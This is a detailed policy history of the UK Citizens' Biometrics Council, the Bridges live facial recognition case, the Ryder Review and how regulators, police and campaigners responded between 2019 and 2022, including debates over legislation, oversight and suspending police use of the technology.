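# The Citizens' Biometrics Council and its influence on UK facial recognition and biometrics policy

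## What the Council was and what it recommended, 2019 to 2021

The Citizens' Biometrics Council was a group of 50 members of the UK public who met between February and October 2020 to consider which uses of biometric technologies are acceptable. Biometric data is derived from a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, fingerprint, voice or gait, and can identify or classify them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that works on data and artificial intelligence, convened the Council. Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, lists the Nuffield Foundation as the Institute's funder and Hopkins Van Mil, a public engagement firm, as the partner that delivered the workshops. The Council used public deliberation, in which a small, varied group hears evidence, discusses it at length and makes recommendations. The Institute published the results in March 2021.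 It had also commissioned a legal review from the barrister Matthew Ryder QC, which appeared in 2022. Members of the Council met again in November 2022 to advise the data protection regulator.

### Live facial recognition and the Bridges case

Much of the public argument in 2019 and 2020 concerned police use of live facial recognition (LFR), which compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist, the set of face images that the system searches for. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal broke the process into six stages. The police first compile the watchlist, and software converts each face on it into a template, a numerical description unique to that image. A camera then films passers-by. The software finds the faces in the footage and measures the features of each one to make its template. It compares these templates with those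 from the watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score. A higher score means the two faces are more likely to match.

Someone then has to set a threshold, the lowest score that counts as a match. If it is too low, the system flags strangers, and if it is too high, the system misses people on the list. Manufacturers usually suggest a value, but most systems let the user change it. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that some police systems now use 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

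South Wales Police used LFR about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, mostly at large public events, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. An officer checked each possible match before colleagues approached anyone. The watchlists held between 400 and 800 people, of whom some were wanted on warrants, some were missing, and others were of possible interest for intelligence purposes. The software immediately deleted the images and templates of people who were not on a watchlist, which was almost everyone the cameras scanned.

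Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who lives in Cardiff, was near the cameras twice, once in a shopping street and once outside a defence exhibition. Supported by the campaign group Liberty, he asked the courts to declare the practice unlawful. He lost in the Divisional Court in September 2019, but on 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal unanimously found for him on three of his five grounds (Court of Appeal, *Press Summary*, 2020). It held that the lack of clear guidance on where the police could use LFR and whom they could put on a watchlist left individual officers too much discretion, in breach of the right to respect for private life. It also found the force's data protection impact assessment deficient, because it was written on the assumption that the cameras did not infringe that right. Finally, it held that the force had breached its equality duty by not taking reasonable steps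 to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

Bridges lost on proportionality, however, because the judges thought the potential benefits were great and the effect on him minor. They also noted no clear evidence that the software was biased. His remaining ground, about a policy document, failed because both deployments came before the Act that required one. The South Wales deployments were overt, although POST describes the case as a ruling on covert use. The judgment left the police free to keep using LFR once they had tighter rules, and it did not require a new Act of Parliament to set those rules.

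### Who had already asked for new rules

The Bridges ruling came while the Council was between workshops, and by then several public bodies had asked for changes to the law. In September 2019 Norman Lamb MP, who chaired the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, said that the committee had already called for a moratorium on facial recognition until a legislative framework was in place. In October the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, asked for a "statutory and binding code of practice". The ICO's *The use of live facial recognition technology by law enforcement* (2019) argues that without a code, police forces would keep making inconsistent judgements about when LFR was necessary and proportionate, and public confidence would suffer.

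Paul Wiles, the Biometrics Commissioner, oversaw police use of DNA and fingerprints but had no remit over faces. Wiles (2020), in *The Frank Dawtry Memorial Lecture*, argued that Parliament should decide the balance between privacy and public benefit, which the police were then deciding for themselves. He noted that Scotland's biometrics bill was already in its final stages, and that the Conservatives' 2019 election manifesto had promised police use of biometrics within "a strict legal framework". By July he was more insistent. Wiles (2020), in *Statement to the 2019 annual report from the Biometrics Commissioner, Paul Wiles*, called the need for new governance urgent in both the public and private sectors.

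Tony Porter, the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, instead wanted the Home Office to update the statutory code for surveillance cameras, which had existed since 2013. In *Regulating law enforcement use of automatic facial recognition* (2019), which was partly a reply to the ICO, he wrote that there was no need to "reinvent the wheel". After Bridges, he said in a formal statement that the Home Office had been "asleep on watch" and asked for an independent review of the law on overt state surveillance, but he still thought that an updated code and national police guidance could satisfy the judgment.

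*The Citizens' Biometrics Council* (Peppin, 2021), the Institute's final report on the Council, says that the ICO and both former commissioners argued that the law was no longer fit for purpose. This simplifies the history, because all three wanted change but disagreed about how much new law it required. Public calls for legislation, including legislation that reached beyond the police, predated the Council's recommendations, which matters for any later claim that the Council influenced policy.

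### The survey and the call for a pause

The Ada Lovelace Institute had also taken a position, calling on companies in early September 2019 to stop selling and using facial recognition temporarily while the public was consulted. It made the call in the press release for *Beyond face value* (2019), its survey of public attitudes, and announced in the same release that it would set up the Council with the ICO's support. A slide presentation by Kind, the Institute's director, also titled *Beyond Face Value*, listed the Institute's work on the subject as the legal review, the Council and "advocating voluntary pause on further deployments".

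YouGov ran the survey online between 12 and 16 July 2019 with 4,109 adults aged 16 and over. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Beyond face value* (2019), 90% knew that facial recognition was used in the UK, but only 53% said they knew anything about it. A majority (55%) wanted the government to limit police use to specific circumstances. The question gave CCTV footage from crime scenes as an example. This use is retrospective facial recognition, which means searching a database with a stored image after the event.

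Other answers showed more support for police use. Some 65% of respondents opposed a government ban on it, and 71% agreed that the police should be able to use the technology in public spaces provided it helped reduce crime. Support was 70% for criminal investigations (one chart in the survey report gives 63%, without explanation) but 49% for day-to-day policing. By contrast, more than three-quarters of respondents were uncomfortable with shops using the technology to track customers or employers using it to screen job applicants. Overall, 46% thought people should be able to consent or opt out. The figure was 56% among minority ethnic respondents, though there were only 236 of them.

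When respondents rated their comfort with a policing scenario from 1 to 10, 29% answered 5 or below. The press release describes this as 29% of the public being uncomfortable with police use in any circumstance, so its figure should be read with care.

Wiles was unimpressed by the polling then available, which he said relied on simple binary questions put to people who did not know the details of what the police proposed. In his February 2020 lecture, he welcomed the more sophisticated work that the Institute was about to begin.

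### Members, workshops and speakers

The Institute planned for 60 members, 30 from the Bristol area and 30 from around Manchester, and chose those places to avoid a London bias. A market research agency recruited them by purposive rather than random sampling, seeking a spread of age, gender, ethnicity, disability, work, social background, urban and rural residence, and attitudes to the use of data. The Institute paid members for each workshop. Some withdrew because of the pandemic and the organisers found a few replacements, which left 50 people who attended most of the sessions. Peppin says explicitly that such a group cannot be statistically representative and should not try to be.

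Each group was to meet for three weekends. When the first lockdown came in March 2020, Manchester had completed one weekend and Bristol two. The organisers postponed the remaining sessions until September, when they resumed on Zoom in sessions of up to two hours, and both groups finished in October. Peppin gives the total as 60 hours. The original plan came to about 36 hours per group, so that figure probably combines both groups' sessions, and a typical member would have attended about half of them.

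Alongside the main workshops, the Institute ran three smaller Community Voices groups, for people from minority ethnic groups, LGBTQI+ people and disabled people. Each had seven to twelve members and met twice, before the main workshops to suggest topics and afterwards to comment on the findings. At least one person from each group also sat on the Council. Peppin reports that members of the LGBTQI+ group felt discussion had centred on racial injustice more than on prejudice against gay and transgender people. The Black Lives Matter protests were in the news for much of that year.

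Fourteen speakers gave evidence, including Griff Ferris of Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against police facial recognition, and Lindsey Chiswick of the Metropolitan Police, which was deploying it. Members also heard from Wiles and Porter, two ICO officials, the technology companies Yoti and Digital Barriers, academics and the office of the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner. An oversight group advised on topics and balance. It included Chiswick, Julie Dawson of Yoti, Ali Shah of the ICO, the academics Jack Stilgoe and Peter Fussey, and two people from The Engine Room, a non-profit.

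Chiswick, Dawson and Shah both advised on the process and spoke to the members. Chiswick also reviewed the draft report, as did an Ed Bridges of Cardiff University, presumably the claimant. These arrangements gave both the police and their critics a chance to object to slanted evidence. They also meant that the ICO, which had already asked for a binding code, was among the Council's supporters, advisers and witnesses.

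Hopkins Van Mil handled recruitment and logistics, facilitated the workshops and helped design them. The Institute set the objectives, researched the materials and speakers, and wrote the analysis. The report does not credit Involve, the public participation charity, and mentions it only in a footnote citing a blog post on digital tools.

### What the members recommended

Members drafted their recommendations in small groups at the end of the process, and the Institute printed them with light grammatical edits. There are 31 statements, some of which repeat one another.

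The most ambitious proposal was for a "Biometrics Act 2020", which Parliament would review every year. Penalties would include prison as well as fines. Every company using biometrics would have a "Biometrics Officer" who answered to an ethics committee. The committee would draw its members from across society, assess all uses of the technology and publish its findings. Other Council members didn't want business or government to lead the drafting of the law, and proposed that an independent panel including members of the public should help to write it.

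Several statements concerned oversight. Members had learned how many bodies oversaw biometrics and thought there were too many. They wanted one independent body to bring governance together and license organisations that wanted to use biometric data. It would consider why an organisation wanted the data and how it would store them, and make sure the organisation did not pass them to other companies. The body "must have some teeth", and members gave the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, as their model. A separate statement proposed a register for the use of biometric technologies, supervised by a broadly representative group that would include the public. Licensing is the hardest of these ideas to trace to the regulators, since the ICO had asked for a code, Porter for an updated code and a review, and Wiles for a decision by Parliament.

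Members also said that nobody should roll out biometric technologies on a large scale until legislation was in place. This would allow trials and small deployments, so it was less restrictive than a ban or the Institute's own proposal to pause all sales and use.

The members set conflicting standards for accuracy. In one statement they asked for 99% in police uses and at least 95% elsewhere, and in another they said that the technology "needs to be 100% accurate". Experts had explained false positives and thresholds to them, but the statements do not define accuracy, and for LFR the definition matters a great deal. If 99% means that the software wrongly flags no more than one passer-by in a hundred, it would permit 5,000 false alerts among the 500,000 faces that South Wales Police may have scanned. If it means that 99 in every hundred alerts are correct, the Metropolitan Police would have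 met the standard in 2024–25, when according to POST 2,067 of its 2,077 alerts were true. Neither definition counts the people on the watchlist whom the cameras missed. The figures show that members wanted very little error, but a regulator could not apply them as written.

Members' views on consent also varied. They wanted people to opt in to private companies' use of biometrics, and they wanted a different approach, with red lines, for the public sector. Some favoured a general right to opt out, with possible exceptions for health and national security. Another statement was that no use was acceptable unless informed consent was at the heart of its design. Taken literally, that would rule out police use of LFR, because the ICO had already concluded that people walking past a camera were highly unlikely to be able to give valid consent. In discussion, members themselves acknowledged that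 anyone intending to break the law would opt out.

Members had "mixed views" on crime prevention. They considered cameras watching a crowd outside a railway station acceptable, but not body-worn cameras, because of the disproportionate effect of these on Black people and other ethnic minorities. They accepted biometrics for national security, though they wanted that term properly defined, and rejected biometrics for social control. They were uneasy about immunity passports, which were under discussion in autumn 2020. Their remaining statements dealt mostly with data security, deleting data when a customer leaves, diversity among software developers, and plain information about who holds what data.

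### The Institute's reading, and the limits of the method

The Institute grouped the statements into three clusters: more comprehensive legislation and regulation, an independent and authoritative oversight body, and minimum standards for design and deployment. It tested the clusters with the oversight group, the Community Voices groups and some of the Council's members. The clusters simplify the original statements. They replace the accuracy figures with advice to minimise errors as far as possible before deployment, and they no longer include a separate demand to hold back large-scale use until there is a law. Peppin mentions that demand only indirectly, by observing that the Institute's call for a moratorium echoed the members' wish for clearer legislation.

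The Institute had its own view on oversight. Peppin warned that a new body would face practical and political obstacles and might add to the confusion, and thought it "more pragmatic" to give an existing one the authority and resources. The candidate was the new Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, a post the Home Office was creating by merging Wiles's and Porter's jobs. The members' wording allows this, since they asked for an independent body but didn't insist on a new one. But to license and punish companies, as the members wanted, the merged office would have needed powers that neither predecessor had. Wiles had told his Leeds audience that he was not a regulator and had no regulatory powers, and the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *What next for automated facial recognition?* (2020) predicted that the merger would weaken oversight in the long term.

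Peppin says that the Council's statements are not a consensus and should be read as "a range of conclusions". The report records no votes, so it is unclear whether many members or only a few supported the Biometrics Act. The evidence supports saying that informed members of the public repeatedly asked for legislation and a stronger watchdog, but not that the Council as a whole demanded a particular measure.

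A more awkward problem is that the Institute had already told companies to stop selling facial recognition before it chose the evidence and the speakers and wrote up the results. One member said that everyone they had heard from, "without fail", had said the matter needed sorting out. This may accurately reflect expert opinion in 2020, and the witnesses did include the police and two companies that sell the technology. But it also means that the members' support for legislation partly reflects what the experts had told them. The members' mixed views on policing and milder position on deployment count against the suspicion that the Institute steered the outcome, because an organisation campaigning for a pause would have had little reason to write either itself.

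An outside firm, URSUS Consulting, observed workshops and planning meetings and collected feedback from members, speakers and others to examine the strengths, limitations and impact of the process. Peppin wrote in March 2021 that its findings would be reported separately, but they are not easy to find, if they were published at all. Almost everything known about how the workshops went comes from the Institute, which convened them.

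## The Ryder Review and the case for new legislation, 2022

In July 2019 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee asked for an independent review of how biometric data could be used and how long it could be kept. The government had still not replied by January 2020, when the Institute commissioned its own review from Matthew Ryder QC, a barrister and former Deputy Mayor for London. It asked him to examine how the law in England and Wales governed biometric data and how that law should change. *The Ryder Review* (Ryder, 2022) made ten recommendations, the main one being a new Act that would bind both public bodies and private companies.

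In its 2021 response to the committee, the government acknowledged that the complexity of the law might be holding back confident use of new technologies. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes this in *Countermeasures*, the policy report it published alongside the Review on 29 June 2022.

### How the Review gathered evidence

According to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute to review governance of biometric data*, the original plan included two public evidence sessions in spring 2020, at the same time as the Council. The pandemic delayed the work, and the published Review relies instead on legal and policy research and on interviews with 24 people between September 2020 and February 2021. The interviewees included two Home Office ministers, regulators, police officers, academics and campaigners. Ryder worked with two other lawyers and a data ethics consultant, and a board of seven outside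 experts advised them.

Ryder thanked the Institute for supporting the project "without ever seeking to direct it", and nothing in the Review suggests otherwise. But Paul Wiles, Tony Porter, Lindsey Chiswick of the Metropolitan Police and Ali Shah of the ICO gave evidence to both the Review and the Council. The two agree that the law is inadequate partly because they heard it from the same witnesses.

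The list of on-the-record witnesses contains no technology company, although the Council had heard from two. Ryder meant to give public and private uses equal attention, but private firms were less willing to take part and most witnesses knew less about private uses. The Review therefore mostly concerns the public sector, and its tenth recommendation is for more research on private use, particularly in workplaces and in partnerships with the police.

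### The DNA database as a warning

Ryder's historical argument starts with a burglary case in which the police kept a man's DNA sample after his acquittal in 1998, when they should have destroyed it. The sample later identified him as the perpetrator of a rape. Parliament responded in 2001 by letting the police take DNA and fingerprints in a wide range of circumstances and keep them almost indefinitely. Within a few years the UK had the largest DNA database in the world. It held data on children and on people who had never been charged, and young Black men were heavily over-represented.

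The British courts, including the House of Lords, saw little wrong with this. In *S and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights disagreed, and Parliament eventually limited retention in the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. Ryder calls the episode a "wrong turn" that took more than a decade to correct, and he fears that facial recognition will follow the same course. The comparison is fair but limited, because Parliament had passed a permissive law on DNA and no specific law on LFR.

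*S and Marper* also set the legal test. An authority that interferes with private life must act "in accordance with law", which for biometric data requires clear and detailed rules on, for example, storage, use, access and destruction. South Wales Police failed the same test in *Bridges*. Ryder was surprised that some witnesses, including ministers who would have to design a new framework, believed the Court of Appeal had declared the force's use of LFR lawful. They had noticed that the court recognised a common-law power to use the technology but had missed its finding that the force exercised that power unlawfully.

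### Gaps in the existing law

No witness thought the current framework was fit for purpose, and nearly all wanted legislation, though Chiswick thought guidance would be enough for LFR. Chris Todd, a senior officer at West Midlands Police, favoured specific rules because his force had to decide case by case how to apply laws that predated the technology.

Witnesses complained most often about oversight. Police witnesses did not know whom to ask for advice. The Biometrics Commissioner and the Surveillance Camera Commissioner had different remits, the ICO covered all personal data, and the Forensic Science Regulator set standards for some biometric evidence. Ministers also split responsibility, with Baroness Williams in charge of biometrics and Kit Malthouse of facial matching. The Home Secretary had set up a board in 2018 to coordinate police use of facial images, but it last met in September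 2019 and no witness mentioned it to Ryder.

A less obvious gap concerns classification, the use of biometric data to sort people into groups or judge their traits without identifying them. The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) gives extra protection to "special category" data, but biometric data qualifies only when an organisation processes it to identify someone uniquely. If an employer analysed applicants' faces to judge their suitability for a job, the data might fall outside this definition. The ICO reads the rule more broadly and expects organisations to comply whenever they use biometrics to learn something about a person or treat them differently. Ryder thought a company could challenge this reading because the law refers to identification.

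Human rights law leaves a further gap because it places duties on public authorities but generally not on companies. The barristers Robin Allen QC and Dee Masters also pointed out to the Review that people can usually bring a claim only after a breach of their rights. Much of what Ryder recommended would require checks before anyone used a system.

### The ten recommendations

The central recommendation is a "technologically neutral" statute, meaning one that sets principles and procedures for all biometrics instead of rules for particular devices. It would cover systems that recognise people by their gait or voice as well as by their face, and the second recommendation would extend it to classification. The Act would apply to testing, piloting, use and evaluation. Before trying a system on the public, an organisation would have to

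- publish an equality impact assessment and a privacy impact assessment, the latter covering effects on groups as well as individuals;
- assess the system's accuracy;
- show that the use was necessary and proportionate, and that no less intrusive method would do; and
- if it was a public body, refer the plan to an ethics board.

Codes of practice for particular sectors or technologies would supply the detail. Ryder's model was Scotland, where the police must comply with the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's code. Breaching the code does not itself create civil or criminal liability, but the Commissioner can issue a compliance notice, and ignoring the notice is contempt of court. Existing duties under human rights, equality and data protection law would continue alongside the new ones.

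Ryder wanted a binding code for LFR as soon as possible and endorsed the ICO's 2019 request for one. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, had published national guidance in March 2022. It recommends that an officer of at least superintendent rank, separate from the operational commander, authorise each deployment in writing. But forces can depart from the guidance, and it excludes joint work with private companies. Ryder's code would cover such work. He had a recent example in the King's Cross estate in London, whose managers had used facial recognition for two years and received images of people of interest from police forces. A code that bound only the police would leave forces free to benefit from a private system with weaker safeguards. He recommended suspending all use of LFR in public until both the Act and the code were in place.

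Public bodies would have to consult the proposed Biometrics Ethics Board before using biometrics on the public, except in rare cases of urgency or sensitivity. Most witnesses from policing opposed making consultation compulsory. Chiswick told the Review that forces would want the board's advice and would ask for it voluntarily. Ryder replied that, if so, a duty to ask would place no extra burden on them. The board could not veto a deployment, but it would publish its advice, and an authority that rejected the advice would have to publish its reasons within 14 days and before going ahead.

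The ninth recommendation was to consolidate oversight under a specialist commissioner with adequate money, powers and expertise. Ryder was open to the commissioner working inside the ICO or independently, but had "significant concerns" about simply adding biometrics to the ICO's existing duties. As the Review went to press, the government announced plans to abolish the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's office and divide its work among other regulators.

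In discussing the new Act, Ryder asks for prior authorisation by a statutory body "or at least prior consultation". A regulator could stop a deployment only if its authorisation were required; otherwise the decision would stay with the police. The ethics board's role is clearly consultative, and the Review does not specify whether the new commissioner would have the power to refuse authorisation.

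### What the Review took from the Council

The Institute promised on its project page for the Council that the members' recommendations would be "taken forward into the Ryder review", but the published review shows little sign of this. It mentions the Council once, in the chapter on evidence. Ryder reports there the ICO's suggestion that citizen councils might be a good way to make sure public opinion was informed before it influenced policy. He adds that his team benefited from the Institute convening such councils during the research, and that they produced "thoughtful recommendations", citing Peppin in a footnote. He does not describe any of the recommendations, and his own 33-page chapter of recommendations does not mention the Council.

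The Institute published the Council's report 15 months before the Review, so timing cannot explain the omission. Where the Review agrees with the Council, Ryder credits other sources. He takes the binding code from the ICO and the ethics board from existing panels in London and the West Midlands, and he cites campaigners, technology companies and the Commons committee in support of the suspension. The Council may have influenced his team in conversation, but the Review contains no evidence of this.

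The proposals also differ on the Council's most distinctive ideas. Its members wanted an ethics committee drawn from across society and a body to license companies. Ryder proposes no licensing scheme, and his board would consist of experts in ethics, human rights and technology, possibly with some retired chief constables, with no places reserved for the public.

Ryder's foreword helps to explain why a public deliberation carried so little weight. He writes that a structured process such as a "citizens' jury" could provide valuable information for policy, but warns that authorities too often rely on the public's "partially understood purported consent", on vague ideas of public opinion, or on having won an election. The ministers he interviewed took the last position, regarding their party's manifesto commitment as sufficient endorsement. Liberty warned that the public could misunderstand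 such complex issues. The government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was concerned instead that a majority may accept technology whose burdens fall mainly on a minority. Ryder concluded that legislators and regulators must decide how to protect fundamental rights, however well informed the public is. On this view, the Council could add useful evidence, but the legal case would have been the same without it.

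### *Countermeasures* and the Institute's proposals

The Ada Lovelace Institute combined the two projects in *Countermeasures*. It used the Council and its own 2019 survey to show that the public wanted safeguards, and the Review to show that the law did not provide them. In January 2022 it presented draft proposals to a group of Council members at an online workshop, asked whether it had represented their recommendations properly, and revised the draft in response to their comments. One member, Alex Paterson, spoke at the launch at the Royal Society, according to the Institute's *The Ryder Review and the future of biometrics governance*.

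The Institute's proposals are closer to the Council's than Ryder's. They include a register of public-sector uses, which members had asked for, and an ombudsperson to hear complaints. A new regulatory function, possibly within the ICO, would require every biometric technology to meet standards of accuracy, reliability and scientific validity. It would then assess the proportionality of any proposed use in the public sector, public services or publicly accessible places, and of any use that would inform a significant decision about someone. These uses would be unlawful without the regulator's approval. This amounts to a licence for each use, although the Institute does not call it one, and it gives the regulator the veto that Ryder did not give his ethics board.

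The report applies the scheme to nine schools in North Ayrshire that began using facial recognition in lunch queues in October 2021. The schools had asked for consent, and 97% of families agreed, but some later said they were unsure what they had agreed to. This example supports Ryder's doubts about consent better than anything in his own Review. Under the Institute's scheme, the regulator would have decided beforehand whether scanning children's faces for lunch payments was proportionate.

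The Ada Lovelace Institute presented the Council's views less carefully in 2022 than in 2021. *Urgent need for new laws governing biometric technologies* (2022), its press release for both reports, states that the Council "agreed on the need for a strong legal framework", although Peppin had warned readers not to treat the members' statements as a consensus.

### Whether to suspend live facial recognition

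The Council, Ryder and the Ada Lovelace Institute all wanted some uses of biometrics paused until Parliament had legislated, but they differed on which ones. Council members opposed large-scale rollout of any biometric technology, which left room for trials. Ryder wanted to stop only LFR, but his pause covered all public use of it, by companies as well as the police, and explicitly included pilots. The Institute wanted a moratorium on "one-to-many" identification (comparing a person with a whole database instead of checking a single claimed identity) in publicly accessible spaces, and on classification both there and in public services.

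The Institute's version covers the widest range of technologies, and its boundaries are the hardest to draw. It is unclear whether police could still have run a street CCTV image through a database after a crime, a use the 2019 survey had given as an example of acceptable limits. The moratorium would not have stopped a private employer from analysing candidates' expressions in online interviews, one of the report's main examples of harmful technology. The Institute gives reasons for its other three recommendations but not for the moratorium. It does not cite the Council's statement on rollout, the nearest support it had, and says elsewhere that the members "did not call for sweeping bans".

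The Equality and Human Rights Commission had already asked for a suspension in March 2020, as Biometric Update's *UK commission wants delay of automated facial recognition, predictive algorithms in policing* reported. Ryder's main arguments for one were the *Bridges* judgment and the number and variety of organisations calling for a ban or pause. These calls support a suspension less than their number and variety suggest, because several organisations were responding to policing in the United States, Amazon's pause applied only to police customers, and the Commons committee would have let existing pilots continue.

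Asress Gikay, a legal scholar at Brunel University London, has argued that a ban or moratorium would be disproportionate and that incremental changes to the existing rules would be better. *Bridges* gives him some support. The Court of Appeal objected mainly to officers' discretion, which tighter policies could reduce without stopping deployments, and it rejected Bridges's argument on proportionality. Ryder went further than the court, as he thought that LFR could not "at present" be used compatibly with human rights. He did not estimate what the police would lose during a suspension, and he set no end date, so it would have lasted until Parliament acted.

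The reply is that incremental change had so far produced only guidance that forces could disregard, written by bodies that disagreed about what *Bridges* meant. South Wales Police had called its deployments pilots, but they were still unlawful. Liberty added that the judges should have considered the effect on everyone in the crowd, not just on one man. These are good reasons for binding rules, but less persuasive reasons to stop every deployment in the meantime, because an interim code with legal force would have addressed most of these concerns.

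Campaigners have since proposed shorter pauses. In its 2026 *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, the civil liberties group Statewatch asked the government, at the very least, to halt the rollout until police forces had undergone thorough data protection and privacy audits. Such a pause is easier to defend as proportionate because it would end when the audits did and would not depend on Parliament passing an Act.

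## How regulators, government, police and campaigners responded, 2021 to 2025

The ICO made the most direct use of the Council's work. In 2022 it was drafting guidance for organisations that handle biometric data, and its staff considered which of the members' recommendations the guidance could address. That summer the ICO and the Institute decided to consult the members on the plans. Hopkins Van Mil contacted the original 50 members, and 32 of them agreed within 48 hours to take part again. Thirty did, and each received £130.

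### The reconvened Council

The members met on Zoom on three evenings in November 2022, for five and a half hours in all. ICO staff described the regulator's powers, its planned guidance and its research into future technologies. Members discussed these in groups of five or six and commented on case studies online between meetings. The Ada Lovelace Institute published the results on 18 August 2023, alongside the ICO's draft guidance. According to the Institute's *Listening to the public* (2023), members broadly thought the ICO had taken strong steps towards meeting their earlier concerns, and many found its treatment of bias, consent and transparency reassuring.

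Members were less convinced about enforcement. Some thought a company worth billions would treat a fine of a few million pounds as a cost of doing business, and wondered whether executives should face prison. Others doubted that the ICO had the resources to inspect so many users of biometrics. When the organisers asked whether rules or guidance mattered more, 25 of 29 members chose rules, meaning binding codes such as a law or an industry standard. The Institute's 2021 report recorded no votes, so this is the firmest figure for what members wanted. It is weaker evidence of support for an Act of Parliament, because an industry standard would also have counted as a rule and the 30 members who returned had volunteered. Many said separately that new legislation was still necessary.

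Members also thought the public knew little about biometrics or the ICO's work. They worried that consent would lose its meaning as the technology spread, and one complained that bank customers who declined voice recognition had to wait longer on the phone. Another feared exclusion from systems that scan hands, "because my fingers aren't straight". Some asked what the ICO could do about a future use that was harmful but legal.

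Even these well-informed members sometimes misunderstood the law. One objected that companies could deploy a biased system and fix the problems later. The Institute added a note explaining that companies cannot lawfully deploy a system they know is biased.

The Institute, rather than the members, then drew up five "considerations" for the ICO. It suggested that the regulator

- treat the guidance as a first step, which codes of conduct or changes in the law might follow;
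- keep consulting others about legislation and argue for the public's interests;
- publicise its enforcement work and write a version of the guidance for the general public;
- encourage accessible technology, with alternatives for people who cannot or will not use it; and
- do more about ethical problems such as consent and categorisation, within its remit.

In the workshops, members had again suggested a public register and licensing or approval for organisations that use biometrics. Neither is among the five considerations, perhaps because the Institute was advising a regulator that could not change the law.

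The ICO acknowledged that the members had "helped us in framing what the law expects organisations to do". This is good evidence that it listened, but the Institute does not identify any passage that the ICO added or rewrote as a result. Some of what members liked, such as practical examples of fair consent, was already in the plans they saw in November. The Council may have influenced those examples, since the ICO had read its 2020 recommendations by then, though regulators write about consent anyway. Ali Shah, the ICO official who had advised the Council in 2020, would be an obvious link between the Council and the plans, but the Institute's account does not mention him.

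The draft guidance also covered only biometric recognition. The ICO left classification, including emotion recognition, to a second consultation. Classification included uses like one members had seen in a video, where a system monitored whether schoolchildren were paying attention. Several members strongly disliked it. Ryder had also found the law weakest on classification.

### Deliberation without a commitment to act

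A year before the Institute published these results, researchers at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab discussed the Council in *Civic Participation in the Datafied Society* (Hintz, Dencik and colleagues, 2022), alongside a Manchester citizens' jury on AI and a London summit on health data. They thought all three had shown that people without expertise could produce detailed proposals on technical subjects, but they objected that these events "do not transfer decision-making power to citizens". The organisers set the agenda and can steer how participants see the issue, and the result may be "participation-washing", in which a public exercise lends legitimacy to a policy that officials would have adopted anyway.

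That charge does not fit the 2020 Council very well. The Institute could not make policy and was criticising existing practice, so the greater danger was that it would use the members to support its own campaign. The charge fits the 2022 workshops better, since a regulator was presenting its own plans. But members criticised the ICO's powers at length and the Institute published the criticism, which one would not expect from a public relations exercise.

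Hintz and colleagues also found that participatory exercises often had the most direct impact when their policy focus was narrow, but that this could limit their wider democratic value. The November workshops are an example. The ICO could use members' comments on its guidance because it controlled that guidance, but it had no authority to enact the binding rules that members wanted most.

No direct reply from the Institute is on record, but its 2023 report contains two partial answers. Hopkins Van Mil, the firm that had run the workshops, wrote that members had already seen their recommendations have an impact and knew that their words would influence the guidance, but it gave no examples. Octavia Reeve, an associate director at the Institute, came closer to conceding the criticism. She wrote that official interest in public participation should be accompanied by scrutiny of how far that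 participation informs policy, and that the Institute needed to find ways to hold policymakers accountable. Neither proposed a duty to respond, such as the one Ryder had designed for his ethics board. The Council's members had no comparable guarantee, though the government could easily have promised them a written answer.

### Reactions to the Ryder Review

Brian Plastow, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, called the Ryder Review "very insightful and well considered" when it was published. In his statement, *Commissioner welcomes independent biometrics review in England and Wales*, he noted that Ryder had commented favourably on Scotland's statutory code.

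Fraser Sampson's reaction mattered more in England and Wales. A former police officer and solicitor, he had held the merged post of Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner since March 2021, and he spoke at the Review's launch. In his report for 2021–22, *Commissioner for the Retention and Use of Biometric Material Annual Report* (2023), he told the Home Secretary that he agreed with others on the need for legislation and guidance. He thought the Review's call for a new Act reflected a need for greater certainty, which would help the police as well as the public.

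Sampson was much less sympathetic to stopping the technology. In *About Face*, an article for a security magazine in late summer 2022, he called himself "often a lone voice" in saying that the police had a case for facial recognition. He would have allowed even LFR in some extreme circumstances, possibly including that year's attack on the New York subway. In his annual report, he wrote that anyone who denies the police a technology takes responsibility for what happens without it. Tony Porter, his predecessor on surveillance cameras, objected directly to the proposed suspension. *'Unethical' not to use LFR as a force for good* (Jacques, 2022) reports Porter's argument that legislation could take years, whereas ministers could put an existing regulator in charge at once.

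Sampson's annual report contains two ideas that the Council had also put forward. He asked whether some uses of facial recognition should require a licence, the members' most unusual proposal, but he connected the idea with an event he had attended at the Biometrics Institute, a separate organisation. He also mistakenly listed a public register of biometric deployments among Ryder's recommendations. *Countermeasures* had proposed the register, and Council members had asked for one in 2020. If Sampson took the idea from *Countermeasures*, a proposal the members had supported reached the Home Secretary under Ryder's name. This is a plausible route for influence, though *Countermeasures* might have proposed a register even if the members had not asked for one.

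In the same magazine article, Sampson discussed the official code for surveillance cameras, which refers to what the public "rightly expects", and asked, "Have we asked the public?" The Institute had done so at length. Sampson had also held his own debate on facial recognition at the London School of Economics in June 2022. About 150 people attended in person or online, and he estimated that 90% of them were involved in the subject in some way. He cautioned that their views could not stand for those of the population. The Council was a better source on what the public thought, although it was not statistically representative either.

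In a brief reply to Ryder, a spokesperson for the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport told Tech Monitor that existing laws already had "very strict requirements" for biometric data and that the department would consider the recommendations "in due course". The reply did not address Ryder's argument that the strictest of those requirements might not apply to classification.

### The plan to abolish the commissioner's office

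Ministers meanwhile planned to reduce the number of regulators. A consultation in late 2021 proposed moving Sampson's functions to the ICO. Sampson and others objected, and on 17 June 2022 the government dropped the part of the plan covering police use of DNA and fingerprints. It said it would consider giving those functions instead to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the state's use of surveillance powers. Sampson called the decision sensible "as far as it goes", according to the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Professor Sampson praises government on a 'decent job'* (2022). But he wanted to know who would oversee newer technologies such as LFR.

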